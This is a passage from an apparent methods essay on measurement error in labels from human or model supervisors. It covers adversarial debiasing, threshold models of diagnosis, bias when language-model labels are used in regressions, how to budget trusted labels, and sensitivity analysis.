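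Guerdan and colleagues attribute this method to Natarajan and colleagues and extend it to error rates that depend on an earlier decision, such as enrolment in the health programme. They still assume that the rates do not vary with the inputs within each decision, and an audit should test this assumption.

### Training the supervisor to avoid a chosen error

When the supervisor is a model, the developer can try to prevent the harmful error instead of correcting it afterwards. Sanford and colleagues do this with *adversarial debiasing*, which trains two models together. The main model predicts the outcome, and an *adversary* looks for a relation between its errors and a chosen variable, such as distance from a road. The main model minimizes

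$$L_{\text{prediction}} - \alpha\,L_{\text{adversary}},$$

so it does better when its predictions are accurate and the adversary's are not. The number α sets how much the second aim counts. A simpler version adds a penalty proportional to the size of the covariance between the error and the variable.

In the simulation where roads had no effect on forest cover, both adversarial debiasing and subtraction gave estimates centred on zero. Subtraction worked better with few labelled points. With the real West African data and 10,000 labelled points, both methods recovered the right relation, and adversarial debiasing was more precise. In one test, increasing α also made a neural network's predictions more accurate, but made a simpler model's predictions less accurate.

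The method needs true outcomes for the training cases, so it suits a developer who can obtain thousands of them. Results varied between runs, and Sanford and colleagues found that an ordinary model or the hand-labelled data alone sometimes did better. Setting α too high can also make predictions useless, because even a coin flip has errors unrelated to roads. A linear adversary can miss a U-shaped error, and an adversary that covers only roads does not correct errors related to other variables.

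### Modelling how the labels arise

Mikhaeil and colleagues instead model how the true outcome becomes a recorded label. In their diabetes example, each person has an unobserved severity that depends on age, weight and other inputs. People have diabetes if their severity is above zero, but doctors diagnose it only above a higher threshold, which depends on whether the person has insurance.

Diagnoses alone cannot determine the thresholds, so Mikhaeil and colleagues set them using published rates of undiagnosed diabetes among insured and uninsured people, and an estimate that about 14% of adults have the disease. On the log-odds scale, the thresholds are about 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people. For someone with a 30% chance of diabetes, the model gives a 26% chance of diagnosis if the person is insured and 23% if not, leaving aside a small term for individual differences.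 Mikhaeil and colleagues can therefore use the model to estimate the rate of disease from the lower rate of diagnosis.

The model's predicted risks closely matched the actual rates in both groups, as measured by blood tests the model had not used. It classified 86.2% of people correctly, only slightly more than the 85.8% for ordinary regression and about the same as a regression trained on the true outcomes.

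This approach needs no trusted label for any individual in the training data, but it assumes that nobody receives a false diagnosis and that insurance is the only measured characteristic that changes the threshold. If poor access to doctors in rural areas also delays diagnosis, the model will still underestimate risk there.

### Measured bias in labels from language models

Economists now use language models to label text, which gives direct evidence of how much label error matters. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, who consider labels used as outcomes, 90% of the labels were correct, but the nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time.

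Ludwig and colleagues tested the use of model labels as outcomes on the text of 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained people had sorted by topic. They had four OpenAI models label the bills with various prompts, then regressed the topic on facts such as the sponsor's party. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for 250 of them as an audit sample. The table shows the range of bias across the middle 90% of combinations of topic, variable and prompt.

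| Model | Bias without correction, in standard deviations of the estimate | How often the uncorrected 95% interval contained the truth (median) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −1.9 to 2.2 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | −1.4 to 1.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | −1.6 to 1.6 | 91% |
| GPT-5-nano | −2.1 to 2.1 | 78% |

After subtraction, the bias stayed within 0.07 standard deviations, and the intervals contained the true value about 93% of the time. The corrected estimates also had a lower mean squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 labels.

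A label used as a regressor causes different problems. In another test, Ludwig and colleagues had models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news and used the labels to explain stock returns. The coefficient on good news for the next day's return ranged from about −2.5 to 0.1 depending on the model and prompt, so an analyst could get almost any result in that range by choosing a prompt.

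*Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) also treats labels as regressors. It cites work by Battaglia and colleagues showing that an error rate below 1% can cause substantial bias. This can happen when a category is rare. Suppose 2% of jobs are remote and a classifier finds all of them, but also marks another 0.5% of jobs as remote by mistake. Only 0.5% of all labels are wrong, but a fifth of the jobs marked as remote are not remote. If the mistakes are otherwise random, the estimated pay difference between remote and other jobs shrinks by a fifth.

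The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeating an analysis on many simulated versions of the data. Christensen and colleagues simulate pairs of true and mistaken labels, using error rates from a small audit, so that the simulations reproduce the bias from the mistaken labels and the analyst can remove it. Resampling only the mistaken labels wouldn't reveal this bias, because the analysis would treat the labels as correct in every version. The audit can come from a separate dataset that lacks the outcome, as long as its error rates apply to the main dataset.

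### Where to spend the money

With n supervisor labels, the mean squared error of a slope is

$$\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

where δ is the bias. More labels reduce only the second term. With m trusted labels and nothing else, the error is σ²ᵤ/(m Var(X)), which is lower than the supervisor can ever achieve once m exceeds σ²ᵤ/(δ² Var(X)). In the essay example, a teacher who adds 0.1 undeserved points per hundred words is worth no more than 25 trusted scores, however many essays the teacher marks. If the undeserved credit is only 0.02 points, the figure is 625.

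These numbers are for a single coefficient. A student that reads whole essays has far more to learn, so 625 trusted scores would probably not be enough to train it, but they could be enough to choose between a few versions of it. Li and Cai prove that the number of trusted labels needed to choose among supervisors depends mainly on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, rather than on how many features the student has.

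| Option | When it is the better use of money |
|---|---|
| More supervisor labels | An audit has found little predictable error, and the student still improves with more data |
| Fewer inputs | The supervisor clearly overvalues a cue, the other inputs don't reveal it, and it adds little real information |
| More trusted labels | Nobody knows which cues mislead the supervisor, or a suspected cue also carries real information |

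A developer who has no trusted labels should usually buy a few hundred before buying more supervisor labels, because an audit with them shows which of the three options to choose next. Removing an input costs almost nothing, but the developer still needs trusted labels to check whether the student has improved.

When trusted labels come from a panel of ordinary annotators with an expert to adjudicate, the budget has to cover both. In the settings Chew and Williams studied, auditing 10 to 20% of cases and sending 10 to 25% of those to the expert worked well. Cases on which the annotators disagreed were more likely to be sent.

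### When nobody can obtain the truth

Sometimes true outcomes are known only for cases other than the ones being studied. A school might borrow another school's audit, for example, but it must decide which findings carry over. Suppose teachers at both schools wrongly pass 20% of undeserving essays and wrongly fail 20% of deserving ones. If half the essays at the audited school deserve to pass, 80% of its passes are correct. If only a tenth deserve to pass at the borrowing school, 31% of its passes are correct. The borrowing school can therefore use the audit's error rates but not its estimate of how often a pass is correct. Dell and Rambachan warn that assumptions about what stays the same can be incompatible, so a researcher has to choose between them.

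Even with no true labels, the patterns of agreement among three supervisors giving yes-or-no labels are enough to estimate the share of true yeses and each supervisor's error rates, provided that each supervisor is better than chance and their mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Independence is a strong assumption, and language models don't meet it. Dell and Rambachan cite a finding by Kim and colleagues that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of benchmarks, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models tended to have more closely related errors.

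The remaining option is *sensitivity analysis*, which tests how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the error. For the slope of 0.75, the school could ask how much undeserved credit the teacher might plausibly give for length. If the teacher gives at most 0.3 undeserved points per hundred words, the true slope is at least 0.45. To conclude that longer essays are no better on average, the school would have to believe that the teacher gives 0.75 undeserved points per hundred words.

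Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend the same approach for models of the reporting process. The analyst varies the numbers that the data cannot determine, or gives them wide ranges, and sees how much the predictions change. Dell and Rambachan describe a version for several language models, in which the analyst assumes limits on how much worse the models do on the new task than on benchmarks and on how often they make mistakes together. This gives a range of possible answers, and the analyst can report how far the models' performance would have to fall below their benchmark performance to change the conclusion.

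The range often depends less on the size of the error than on whether it can differ between groups. Suppose a teacher passes 40% of long essays and 30% of short ones, and the school is confident that the false-positive rate is at most 10% and the false-negative rate at most 20%. The true share that deserves to pass is

$$\frac{P(W=1) - a_0}{1 - a_0 - a_1},$$

which lies between 33% and 50% for long essays and between 22% and 38% for short ones. If the error rates are the same at both lengths, more long essays deserve to pass, by 10 to 14 percentage points. If the rates can differ, the two ranges overlap, and the school cannot tell which group is better.
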